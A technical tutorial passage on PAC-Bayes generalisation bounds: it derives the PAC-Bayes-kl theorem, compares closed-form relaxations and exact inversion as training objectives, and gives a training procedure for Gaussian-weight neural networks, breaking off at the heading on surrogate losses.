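# Training neural networks by minimising a PAC-Bayes generalisation bound

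## What a PAC-Bayes bound says

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit, computed from the training data alone, on the error that a randomised predictor will make on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The limit holds with high probability over the draw of the training data, but it can fail if the sample is unusually unrepresentative. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions in the formula, called the prior and the posterior. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. Gradient descent can minimise such a bound, so it can serve as a neural network's training objective and also provide a guarantee on the trained network's error.

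### Why low training error guarantees nothing

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. A loss function scores that label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* L is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the training data. We cannot compute L because we do not know that distribution, but we can compute the *empirical risk* L̂, the average loss on the n training examples. Training lowers L̂ in the hope of lowering L too. *Overfitting* means that L ends up well above L̂.

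Neural networks can overfit by memorising their training data. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) starts from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels and found that ordinary training still reduced the training error to about zero. A network trained this way does no better than chance on new images with random labels.

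If a classifier is chosen before seeing any data, L̂ is an average of n independent scores with mean L, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that L exceeds L̂ by more than √(log(1/δ)/2n) is at most δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.012. The argument fails after training, because training selects the classifier for its low loss on the same examples. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) handles a finite list of M classifiers in the standard way, by requiring the margin to hold for all of them at once. The chances of failure add up, so log(1/δ) becomes log(M/δ), and the bound then covers whichever classifier training picks. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a best empirical risk of 0.26, the upper bound on the risk is 0.322.

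This repair does not work for neural networks. Alquier takes a toy network with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and weights that can only be −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, and with 10,000 examples the formula gives a limit of about 5.9 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which the formula does not give, but both values are above 1.) A bound like this is *vacuous*, meaning no better than guessing or than the trivial limit of 100% error. If the weights can take any real value, the list of networks is infinite and log M is meaningless. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces log M with a quantity that depends on the weights training reaches and how precisely it has to specify them.

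### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The *prior* P is a probability distribution over the network's weights, chosen without using the data on which the bound will be evaluated. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. The *posterior* Q is the distribution over weights that training produces, for instance a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight. The names mislead people who know Bayesian statistics. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) points out that P is only a reference distribution and Q can be any distribution. Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule, and there is in general no "true" posterior for it to approximate.

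Q defines a *randomised network*, which draws fresh weights from Q for each new input and predicts with them. Its risk L(Q) and empirical risk L̂(Q) are the averages of L and L̂ over weights drawn from Q.

The *KL divergence* KL(Q||P) measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under Q and the probability under P. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose there are only two possible networks, A and B, and P gives each a probability of 0.5. If after training Q gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, then

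KL(Q||P) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If P had given A a probability of only 0.01 and B 0.99, the divergence for the same Q would have been 3.82 nats. The divergence is zero only if Q equals P, and it is large when Q gives high probability to networks that were improbable under P.

If P is uniform over a list of M classifiers and Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q||P) is exactly log M, the same term as in the earlier bound for such a list. If half of the classifiers fit the data equally well, Q can spread uniformly over that half, and the KL term drops to log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large M is. If the weights are continuous and P is a Gaussian, a Q that puts all its probability on one exact weight vector has infinite KL divergence from P. The bound therefore applies to a randomised network and gives no useful guarantee for the single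 network that ordinary training returns.

### The theorem

Fix a prior P, a loss that lies between 0 and 1, and a failure probability δ. Draw n independent examples from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, every distribution Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q) || L(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The small kl on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins,

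kl(q||p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

so that the 0.368 above is kl(0.9||0.5). Here the two biases are the error rate of the randomised network on the training data, which one can measure, and its error rate on new data, which one cannot. By the theorem these two numbers lie close together, within a tolerance K.

The tolerance K is the *complexity*, a penalty per training example. KL(Q||P) grows as training moves the weights away from the prior and narrows their distribution. δ is the accepted probability of drawing an unrepresentative training set, and a smaller δ makes K larger, but only logarithmically. The 2√n comes from the proof and adds little. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, log(2√n/δ) is 9.2 nats, or 0.00015 per example, so for a network that has learned much, nearly all of the penalty is the KL term.

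To turn this into a limit on the risk, one looks for the largest p with kl(L̂(Q)||p) ≤ K. No simple formula gives that p, but a root-finding routine gets it easily. An example in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) has 1,000 examples, KL(Q||P) = 5, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.30. K is then about 0.012 and the risk is at most 0.374. (The paper gives 0.373, because it uses the exact sum for which 2√n is a convenient upper limit.)

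For a given K, the allowed gap between the empirical risk and the risk depends on the empirical risk. With K = 0.01, the risk can be as high as 0.367 when the empirical risk is 0.30, but no higher than 0.00995 when the empirical risk is zero. This matters for neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly.

Several people developed the theorem into this form. McAllester's 1999 version limits the plain difference between L(Q) and L̂(Q) by a square root. Langford and Seeger replaced the difference with the coin divergence in 2001. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), first circulated in 2004, reduced the dependence on n from log(2n) over n − 1 to log(2√n) over n. The improvement is mostly that the same limit holds with a smaller δ. With 10,000 examples, a limit that the older formula guaranteed with a failure probability of 1 in 100 now holds with one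 below 1 in 10,000.

### Why it holds

The proof has to deal with the fact that Q depends on the data while P does not. Its first step, the *change of measure*, exchanges an average under Q for an average under P. For any bounded function h of the weights,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log E_P[e^h].

Donsker and Varadhan proved this in general, and the reason is short. Reweight P by the factor e^h and normalise it. The KL divergence of Q from this new distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left-hand side, and a KL divergence is never negative. Now let h(w) be n · kl(L̂(w)||L(w)), which is large for a weight vector w whose training error is far from its risk. Because kl is convex, its value at the averages is at most the average of its values, and so

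n · kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) ≤ KL(Q||P) + log Z, where Z = E_P[exp(n · kl(L̂(w)||L(w)))].

Z contains the data and the prior. It does not contain Q.

The next step uses *Markov's inequality*: a random quantity that is never negative exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. Z is never negative and depends on the random draw of training examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most its mean divided by δ. Maurer regards this as the loosest step of the proof.

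What remains is the mean of Z, the *binomial moment*. Since P does not depend on the data, one may reverse the order of the two averages and first average over all possible training sets while holding w still. For a fixed w under the 0-1 loss, the number of training errors k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin with bias L(w). When one writes out the expectation, the powers of L(w) in the coin-toss probabilities cancel against those inside the exponential, and the sum that is left is

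Σ (n choose k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k), with k running from 0 to n.

This expression does not depend on the unknown risk, so its value is the same for every network. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to show that it lies between √n and 2√n. His argument for the upper limit requires n ≥ 8, and a quick computation confirms the limit for smaller n. If losses can take any value between 0 and 1, the expectation is no larger. Replacing Z with 2√n/δ and dividing by n gives the theorem.

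Whether the formula needs the √n is an old open question. Maurer showed that the same sum is at least √n, so removing the √n from the formula would require a different proof.

### Why one may minimise it

The inequality can fail only in the second step, when Z is large, and Z is the same for every Q. If Z is small for the training set, the inequality therefore holds for all distributions over weights at the same time. One can look at the data first, search through as many Q as one likes, keep the one with the lowest limit on its risk, and quote that limit with the same δ as if one had chosen this Q in advance. McAllester proposed this way of learning in 1999. The search needs no further correction because the KL term already accounts for it. A Q that fits the peculiarities of the sample has to move away from P, which raises its limit.

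Only Q can be chosen using the training data. The third step is valid only if P does not depend on the training set, so setting P equal to Q after training makes the KL term zero but the certificate invalid. δ must also be fixed in advance.

### The rival: a held-out test set

A much older way to get a guarantee is to set m examples aside, train on the rest, and count the number of errors, k, on the m examples. Because training never used these examples, the network counts as fixed and the bound needs no correction for selection. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) gives two versions. The binomial tail bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in m trials is still at least δ. The Chernoff bound is looser but simpler, kl(L̂||L) ≤ log(1/δ)/m, where L̂ is now the average error on the held-out examples.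 It has the same form as the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem without the KL term, and when Q = P and m = n, the right-hand sides differ only by log(2√n)/n.

The table uses these formulas to bound the risk when the observed error is 2% on 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The examples are held out in the first two rows and are the training examples in the rest.

| Bound | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| Held-out set, binomial tail | 2.9% |
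| Held-out set, Chernoff | 3.3% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, KL term 0 | 4.2% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, KL term 5 nats | 5.0% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, KL term 100 nats | 15.8% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, KL term 1,000 nats | 67% |

A KL divergence of one nat per training example is enough to ruin the guarantee. The held-out bound uses up data, because its 1,000 examples cannot also be used for training. This loss is negligible with a million examples but serious with a few dozen. PAC-Bayes is attractive because all the data can be used for both learning and certifying, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call self-certified learning. Foong and colleagues tested this advantage on synthetic one-dimensional classification tasks with roughly 30 to 60 examples, where they could tune the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound for tightness. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the held-out Chernoff bound but looser than the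 held-out binomial tail bound. These conditions were close to the best one could construct for PAC-Bayes, so the held-out set remains the standard to beat if one only wants a tight bound.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the average loss of the randomised network over new examples and draws of the weights. A particular network drawn from Q may have a loss above the bound. So may the *mean network*, whose weights are the mean of Q, although people usually want to deploy that one. Dziugaite and Roy list tighter control of the mean network's error as a remaining goal.

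The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the training set. If many teams each collected their own training set and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a false bound. A team can't tell from its own data whether its bound is false.

The bound assumes that the examples are independent and that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. A certificate computed on data from one hospital's scanner therefore doesn't cover data from another's. The form given here also requires a bounded loss. This doesn't restrict error counting, but it is somewhat inconvenient for the cross-entropy loss normally used to train networks, which has no upper limit. Alquier surveys versions of the theorem for dependent data, shifted data and unbounded losses, but these need assumptions of their own.

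The bound also applies only to average risk, so a network with a risk of 2% may be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data. Simeone and Romano (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that generalisation bounds of this sort give no usable measure of uncertainty for individual inputs. They point instead to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels with a chosen probability of containing the right one, though that probability is also an average over inputs.

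### Where the idea comes from

The idea of penalising a network for the precision of its weights predates the PAC-Bayes theorem. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp took it from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest message describing both the model and its errors. They trained networks by minimising the squared error plus the KL divergence between a posterior and a prior over the weights. According to Dziugaite and Roy, these networks had hundreds of inputs, 4 hidden units and several hundred training examples, and Hinton and van Camp did not compute a bound on the error.

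Langford and Caruana did so in 2001, for networks with 2 hidden units and again several hundred examples. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by more than, say, 1%. They used these tolerances, multiplied by a common scaling factor, as the widths of a Gaussian posterior and applied the PAC-Bayes theorem to it. The procedure does not carry over to large networks, where almost any single weight can move a long way without effect, so its tolerance is a poor guide to how far all the weights can move together. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy avoided this problem by using gradient descent to adjust all the means and widths jointly, with the bound itself as the objective.

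## Turning the bound into something gradient descent can minimise

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem keeps kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) at or below K, but gradient descent needs an explicit number that changes smoothly with the means and widths of Q. The natural choice is the largest risk that the theorem still allows,

B = kl⁻¹(L̂, K) = the largest p between L̂ and 1 with kl(L̂||p) ≤ K.

L̂ and L are short for L̂(Q) and L(Q). Because B has no simple formula, most work on neural networks has minimised a simpler expression that is never smaller than B, although differentiating B itself takes only a little more effort.

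Any such objective also needs a loss with a useful gradient. The number of errors doesn't have one, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions. During training, L̂ is therefore the average of a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy that has been clipped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formulas in this section hold for any loss in that range.

### Inverting the divergence numerically

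As p rises from L̂ towards 1, kl(L̂||p) rises from 0 without limit, so it crosses K exactly once. Bisection finds this crossing by repeatedly halving the interval from L̂ to 1 and keeping the half that contains the crossing. For L̂ = 0.02 and K = 0.01, the first midpoint is 0.51. The divergence there is 0.61, which is far above K, so the crossing is at a smaller p. At the next midpoint, 0.265, the divergence is 0.23, which is still too large. After thirty halvings the interval is about a billionth wide, which gives B = 0.0465. Dziugaite and Roy used Newton's method instead, which reaches the same number in fewer steps.

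One can compute the risk certificate by this exact inversion after training with any objective, because the theorem holds for every Q. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do so for all their networks. The looseness of a training objective therefore affects the certificate only by influencing which Q training produces.

### Pinsker's inequality and the classic bound

The closed forms come from replacing kl(L̂||L) with something smaller that one can solve for L. The slope of kl(L̂||p) with respect to p is

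(p − L̂) / (p(1 − p)),

and kl(L̂||L) is the area under this slope between p = L̂ and p = L. If one puts a constant at least as large as p(1 − p) in the denominator, the area can only shrink, and the integral becomes easy.

The product p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. With 1/4 in its place the area is 2(L − L̂)², which gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(L̂||L) ≥ 2(L − L̂)². Since the theorem keeps the left side below K,

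L ≤ L̂ + √(K/2).

This is the *classic* bound, McAllester's 1999 bound with Maurer's better constants. Dziugaite and Roy trained their networks on essentially this expression. In the example it gives 0.02 + √0.005 = 0.0907, nearly twice the exact value.

The classic bound is loose here because it uses Pinsker's inequality, which treats p(1 − p) as 0.25. The answer lies between p = 0.02 and p = 0.05, where p(1 − p) is only about 0.02 to 0.05. With no training errors, the exact limit is 1 − e^(−K), which is about K when K is small, whereas the classic bound gives √(K/2). For K = 0.01, the two limits are about 0.01 and 0.0707.

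### The quadratic bound

Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, introduced a form meant for small losses. If L is below L̂ there is nothing to prove, so suppose L > L̂. For every p between the two, p(1 − p) ≤ p ≤ L. With L in the denominator the area becomes

kl(L̂||L) ≥ (L − L̂)² / (2L),

which is the *refined Pinsker inequality*. Together with the theorem it gives (L − L̂)² ≤ 2LK, or

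L − L̂ ≤ √(2LK).

The unknown L now stands on both sides. Write x for √L and move everything to the left:

x² − √(2K)·x − L̂ ≤ 0.

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds only between its two roots, and x is at most the larger one:

x ≤ (√(2K) + √(2K + 4L̂)) / 2 = √(K/2) + √(L̂ + K/2).

Squaring gives the quadratic bound,

L ≤ (√(L̂ + K/2) + √(K/2))².

The bound expands to L̂ + K + √(2L̂K + K²). In the example, it equals (√0.025 + √0.005)² ≈ 0.0524, which is well below the classic bound's 0.0907 and within 0.006 of the exact value.

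### The λ bound

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, had started from the same inequality, L − L̂ ≤ √(2LK), and removed the root in another way. For positive a, b and λ, √(ab) ≤ (λa + b/λ)/2. With a = L and b = 2K this gives

L − L̂ ≤ λL/2 + K/λ.

Collecting the terms in L and dividing by 1 − λ/2, which is positive for λ below 2, yields

L ≤ L̂/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

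For a fixed λ, this is a weighted sum of the empirical risk and the complexity. The weights depend on λ, and a poor choice loosens the bound. In the example, λ = 1 gives 0.060 and λ = 0.1 gives 0.126. We can choose λ after seeing the data because the derivation only applies algebra to the theorem, so the inequality holds for all λ between 0 and 2 at once, with the same δ.

What is the best λ? Call the quadratic bound B₂. It is the value at which the inequality in L becomes an equality, so B₂ = L̂ + √(2B₂K). Apply the inequality for √(ab) to this root, with a = B₂ and b = 2K. The same rearrangement as before shows that B₂ is at most the λ bound, whatever λ is. The two sides are equal when λB₂ = 2K/λ, that is, when λ = √(2K/B₂). Inserting the formula for B₂ and simplifying gives

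λ* = 2 / (√(2L̂/K + 1) + 1).

So for every Q, minimising the λ bound over λ gives the quadratic bound. In the example, λ* = 2/(√5 + 1) = 0.618, and the two terms are 0.0289 and 0.0234, which add up to 0.0524 as before. The minimiser λ* never exceeds 1, and it falls as L̂ grows relative to K.

Thiemann and colleagues introduced λ, even though it then has to be eliminated, because they wanted convexity. The exact bound B is awkward to minimise because it is not convex in Q, and most earlier work had replaced it with a linear trade-off tuned by cross-validation (repeated training with different parts of the data held out). The λ bound is convex in Q for a fixed λ and convex in λ for a fixed Q. For a fixed λ, the best Q gives each classifier its prior probability times exp(−λn·L̂(w)), normalised. Alternating between this update and the formula for λ* lowers the bound at every step.

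The bound is not jointly convex, so the alternating procedure could in principle stop at a local minimum. Thiemann and colleagues proved that only one minimum exists under certain conditions, and in their experiments they found only one even where those conditions failed. They applied the method to weighted combinations of many weak classifiers, each trained on a small subsample, and it matched support vector machines tuned by cross-validation. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, still presents the procedure in this form.

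Most of the convexity is lost in a neural network, because it holds over the set of all distributions Q, and Gaussians with trainable means and widths are a small, non-convex subset. The best Q for a fixed λ also cannot be computed in practice, because its normalising constant is an average over all weight vectors. Only the alternation between Q and λ carries over, with gradient steps on Q replacing the exact update. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) minimises a λ form of the bound over Q in this way, then computes the best λ from a formula rather than by gradient descent.

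### When the two objectives end at different places

For any Q, minimising the λ objective over λ gives the quadratic objective, so the two have the same best Q for a given prior. Their gradients with respect to Q's parameters also agree at λ = λ*, because the derivative of the λ objective with respect to λ is zero there. A run that reset λ to λ* before each full-data gradient step would therefore follow the same path as a run on the quadratic objective.

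The published runs do not behave like this. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected network with a data-free prior on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. In the λ run, they started λ at 1.0 and trained it by gradient descent along with the weights. The quadratic run ended with a surrogate loss of 0.0277 and a KL term of 0.138 nats per example, and the λ run ended with 0.0218 and 0.186. With δ = 0.025, as in their runs, the quadratic formula gives 0.330 at the quadratic run's end point and 0.414 at the λ run's. No value of λ brings the λ objective below 0.414 at the λ run's end point. The λ run finished at a point where its own objective is clearly higher than at the quadratic run's end point.

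The way they selected runs is a likelier cause of that gap than a badly set λ. At the end point itself, λ* is 0.947, and leaving λ at 1 would raise the value only from 0.414 to 0.415. For each objective, they tried a grid of prior scales, learning rates and momentum values, and kept the run with the best certificate for the 0-1 loss, which is not the quantity that training minimised. The run they kept for the classic objective scores 0.241 in the quadratic formula, well below the 0.330 of the run trained on that formula.

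These runs therefore do not minimise the objectives they are named after. The quadratic and λ bounds are the same at the best λ, so a difference between their results reflects the optimiser, the selection rule and perhaps the prior scale, and is not evidence that either bound is better.

### Two tighter closed forms

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, added two closed forms. One sharpens the refined Pinsker inequality. For p between L̂ and L, p is at most L and 1 − p is at most 1 − L̂, so the denominator can be L(1 − L̂) instead of the L used in the quadratic bound. The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives the quadratic bound with K(1 − L̂) in place of K. They call this bound TRP, for "tighter refined Pinsker". It is always at least as tight as the quadratic bound, but the difference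 is slight when L̂ is small.

The other form, RTS, refines a 2013 bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin, L̂ + 2K + √(2L̂K), and halves its middle term:

L ≤ L̂ + K + √(2L̂K).

The conversion relies on the inequality kl(L̂||L) ≥ L − √(2L̂L − L̂²) for L ≥ L̂. Both sides are zero at L = L̂, so the inequality holds if the left side grows at least as fast as the right as L increases. The left side has slope (L − L̂)/(L(1 − L)), which is at least 1 − L̂/L. The right side has slope 1 − L̂/√(2L̂L − L̂²), which is at most 1 − L̂/L because 2L̂L − L̂² is at most L².

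The RTS form is the multiplied-out quadratic bound, L̂ + K + √(2L̂K + K²), without the K² under the root. Dropping K² makes little difference when K is much smaller than L̂, but at zero empirical risk it halves the bound from 2K to K, which is almost the exact value.

### Which form is tightest where

The table gives the value of every form at three points. The first is the running example. The second has a large empirical risk. The third combines a small empirical risk with a complexity of 0.14, close to the value that the quadratic run on MNIST reached with a data-free prior.

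| Form | Limit on the risk | L̂ = 0.02, K = 0.01 | L̂ = 0.30, K = 0.01 | L̂ = 0.02, K = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | L̂ + √(K/2) | 0.0907 | 0.3707 | 0.2846 |
| Quadratic, and λ bound at λ* | (√(L̂ + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 0.0524 | 0.3881 | 0.3187 |
| TRP | quadratic, with K(1 − L̂) for K | 0.0519 | 0.3722 | 0.3131 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | L̂ + 2K + √(2L̂K) | 0.0600 | 0.3975 | 0.3748 |
| RTS | L̂ + K + √(2L̂K) | 0.0500 | 0.3875 | 0.2348 |
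| Exact inversion | kl⁻¹(L̂, K) | 0.0465 | 0.3672 | 0.1885 |

At an empirical risk of 0.30, the classic bound is the best closed form, only 0.0035 above the exact value. It uses Pinsker's inequality, which replaces p(1 − p) with 0.25. This is close, because p(1 − p) lies between 0.21 and 0.23 for p between 0.30 and 0.37. The quadratic bound replaces p(1 − p) with L, which is about 0.37 to 0.39 and so further off.

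Pinsker's inequality and its refinement have the same denominator when L = 1/4, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give this as the point where one becomes tighter than the other. Here L is the value of the bound, not the empirical risk. In the third column the empirical risk is only 2%, but the classic bound is tighter than the quadratic one because K alone pushes both bounds above 1/4. A network with a data-free prior often finishes training with a bound above 1/4, so it is misleading to call the quadratic bound tighter for networks that fit their training data well.

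RTS is tighter than the classic bound exactly when 2√L̂ + √(2K) < 1, which holds in the first and third columns but not the second. García-Pérez and colleagues mapped all combinations of L̂ and K and found that three closed forms are enough: RTS where both are small, TRP where the empirical risk is very large, and the classic bound everywhere else, which is the largest area. The Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is worse than the classic one in two of the three columns, although surveys have described it as an improvement.

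The exact inversion gives the tightest bound in every column because all the others are relaxations of it. It is tighter than the best closed form by a small margin in the first two columns and by 0.046 in the third.

### Differentiating the exact inversion

Gradient descent can minimise B without an explicit formula for it, because it needs only the gradient of B with respect to Q. We can find that gradient by differentiating the equation that defines B.

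Let θ be one trainable number in Q, such as the mean of a single weight. For every value of θ, kl(L̂||B) = K. If θ moves a little, both sides must change by the same amount:

(∂kl/∂L̂)·(∂L̂/∂θ) + (∂kl/∂B)·(∂B/∂θ) = ∂K/∂θ.

The derivative with respect to B is the slope from before, (B − L̂)/(B(1 − B)). The derivative with respect to L̂ is −C, where

C = log( B(1 − L̂) / (L̂(1 − B)) ).

Solving for ∂B/∂θ gives

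∂B/∂θ = [B(1 − B)/(B − L̂)] · (C·∂L̂/∂θ + ∂K/∂θ).

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this derivative exists if the slope with respect to B is nonzero, which is true when B > L̂. This condition always holds because K is positive even when Q = P.

Each training step estimates L̂, computes K, finds B by bisection and calculates the two coefficients. Backpropagation gives the gradients of L̂ and K. In the running example, the factor in front is 1.67 and C is 0.87, so B rises by 1.46 per unit increase in L̂ and by 1.67 per unit increase in K. Under the classic bound, these rates would be 1 and 3.54.

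Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, used this gradient to train linear classifiers with Gaussian weights. They also showed how it relates to a bound published by Catoni in 2007. For a constant C > 0 fixed in advance, Catoni's bound is

L ≤ (1 − exp(−C·L̂ − K′)) / (1 − e^(−C)), with K′ = (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/n.

For a fixed C, minimising Catoni's bound over Q means minimising the weighted sum C·L̂ + KL(Q||P)/n. Germain and colleagues proved that with the best possible C, the bound equals the exact inversion kl⁻¹(L̂, K′). This is the same C that appears in the gradient above, so gradient descent on B amounts to gradient descent on Catoni's weighted sum, with C reset at every step to its best current value.

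Catoni's bound requires choosing C before seeing the data, or accepting a looser bound that covers several values. The exact inversion has no such constant, but it adds log(2√n) to K. Germain and colleagues also found the inversion's objective easier to minimise. It is not convex, but it tended to have a single local minimum, so one run of gradient descent was enough. For the weighted sum, they restarted 10 times when C was at most 10 and 100 times when it was larger.

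Implicit differentiation was still in use when García-Pérez and colleagues reintroduced it for neural networks in 2025, although they wrote that recent work seemed to have overlooked it. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, published both partial derivatives and trained Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, on the exact bound. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) passes the derivatives to PyTorch, a library for training networks, which applies the chain rule automatically. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, trained neural networks on the exact inversion. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) builds the inversion into training as an implicit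 layer, a step whose output is the solution of an equation. The gradient in the main text of the 2025 preprint is correct, but the appendix has the wrong sign on the K term. The abstract of the published version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (2026), no longer lists implicit differentiation among the contributions.

García-Pérez and colleagues point out that a closed form harms training when it gives the wrong ratio between the coefficients of ∂L̂/∂θ and ∂K/∂θ, because that ratio determines how much the empirical loss must fall to justify an extra nat of KL divergence. Numerical error in the bound does no harm by itself, since adding a constant to an objective changes its value but not its gradient. A closed form has the wrong ratio over most of the range, and the error in the ratio shifts as L̂ and K change during training. The exact gradient has the right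 ratio everywhere for the loss used in training, with no λ to tune and no choice between formulas.

So far the gain on neural networks has been modest. On MNIST, García-Pérez and colleagues report certificates for the surrogate loss of 0.171 with the quadratic objective, 0.167 with RTS and 0.165 with the exact inversion. The right ratio is also guaranteed only for the loss in the objective, while people usually want a certificate for the 0-1 loss.

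Dziugaite and Roy avoided the exact inversion in 2017 because, when K is very large, B sits just below 1 and barely responds to changes in Q. With L̂ = 0.5 and K = 5, B is within about 0.00001 of 1, and its derivative with respect to K is about 0.00002, against 0.16 for the classic bound. They describe the derivative as zero, though it is only tiny. Gradient descent starting from such a point with an ordinary learning rate would make almost no progress. The classic bound is above 1 there, and so useless as a guarantee, but its slope is still large enough to train on. Foong and colleagues find a more severe form of the problem in a wider family of bounds, where the bound can equal 1 and its gradient can be exactly zero.

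The difficulty depends on where training starts. If Q starts equal to P, K is almost zero, and the problem arises only if the KL term later grows to several nats per example. Dziugaite and Roy started from a network that ordinary training had already moved away from its initial weights. Reeb and colleagues found gradient descent on the exact bound robust for their Gaussian processes without such pretraining.

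## The training algorithm and the certificate

Training starts with Q equal to the prior and updates Q by gradient descent on one of the objectives above. Certification then holds Q fixed and computes an upper bound on its risk, usually for a different loss from the one minimised in training.

### One training step

For neural networks, Q is usually a *diagonal Gaussian*. Each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the weights vary independently, so a network with half a million weights has a million trainable parameters. At the start of training, every μ equals the prior mean and every σ equals the prior standard deviation, so the KL term is zero.

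The difficulty is the gradient of L̂(Q), an average over all weight vectors that Q could produce. No formula gives this average. One can estimate it by drawing a weight vector and running the network, but a number that comes out of a random draw has no obvious derivative with respect to μ and σ. *Reparametrisation* solves this. Draw V from a standard Gaussian and set

W = μ + σ·V.

W then has the distribution Q, all the randomness is in V, and W is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ.

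If a weight has μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.10, a draw of V = 1.2 gives W = 0.50 + 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.62. Suppose backpropagation gives a loss gradient of 2 with respect to W at that point. The gradient is then 2 for μ and 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for σ. Another draw, V = −1.2, gives W = 0.38. If the gradient with respect to W is −2 there, the gradient is −2 for μ and −1.2 × −2 = 2.4 for σ. The two gradients for μ cancel, but both gradients for σ are positive, so gradient descent on the loss reduces σ. This happens because the mean lies at the bottom of a valley in the loss. The KL term opposes the reduction, because a narrow Q is far from P.

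The KL term itself needs no sampling. For two diagonal Gaussians it is a sum over the weights of

½ · [ (μ − μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 − log(σ²/σ₀²) ],

where μ₀ is the centre of the prior and σ₀ its scale. To keep σ positive, the algorithm trains a number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + e^ρ). With the quadratic objective, the procedure of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is as follows.

```
input: prior centre μ₀, prior scale σ₀, n training examples,
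       failure probability δ, learning rate α

μ ← μ₀
ρ ← log(exp(σ₀) − 1)                     so that σ = σ₀ and KL = 0
for each batch of training examples:
    draw V from a standard Gaussian
    σ ← log(1 + exp(ρ))
    W ← μ + σ·V
    L̂ ← mean surrogate loss on the batch with weights W
    K ← (KL(μ, σ || μ₀, σ₀) + log(2√n/δ)) / n
    f ← (√(L̂ + K/2) + √(K/2))²
    g ← gradient of f with respect to W, by backpropagation
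    μ ← μ − α·(g + ∂f/∂μ)
    ρ ← ρ − α·(g·V/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ)
return μ, ρ
```

The derivatives ∂f/∂μ and ∂f/∂ρ come from the KL term alone. The n in K is the size of the whole training set, even though L̂ is computed on one batch. With 60,000 images in batches of 250, dividing by the batch size instead would make the penalty 240 times too large.

One draw and one batch give a noisy but unbiased estimate of L̂. Clerico and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gradient of the objective is also unbiased if the objective is linear in L̂, as the classic and λ objectives are. The quadratic objective and the exact inversion are nonlinear in L̂, so their gradients are somewhat biased, though the bias seems to be small. For one trained MNIST network, Clerico and colleagues drew 10,000 estimates of the training error, and the slope of the exact bound varied by only ±0.8% within two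 standard deviations of their average.

A gradient computation takes at most about twice as much compute as in ordinary training. Both gradients reuse the same g, so one forward and one backward pass are enough, and the only extra work is drawing the noise and evaluating the KL formula. The trainable parameters take twice as much memory. Computing the certificate later requires much more computation.

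### The surrogate loss

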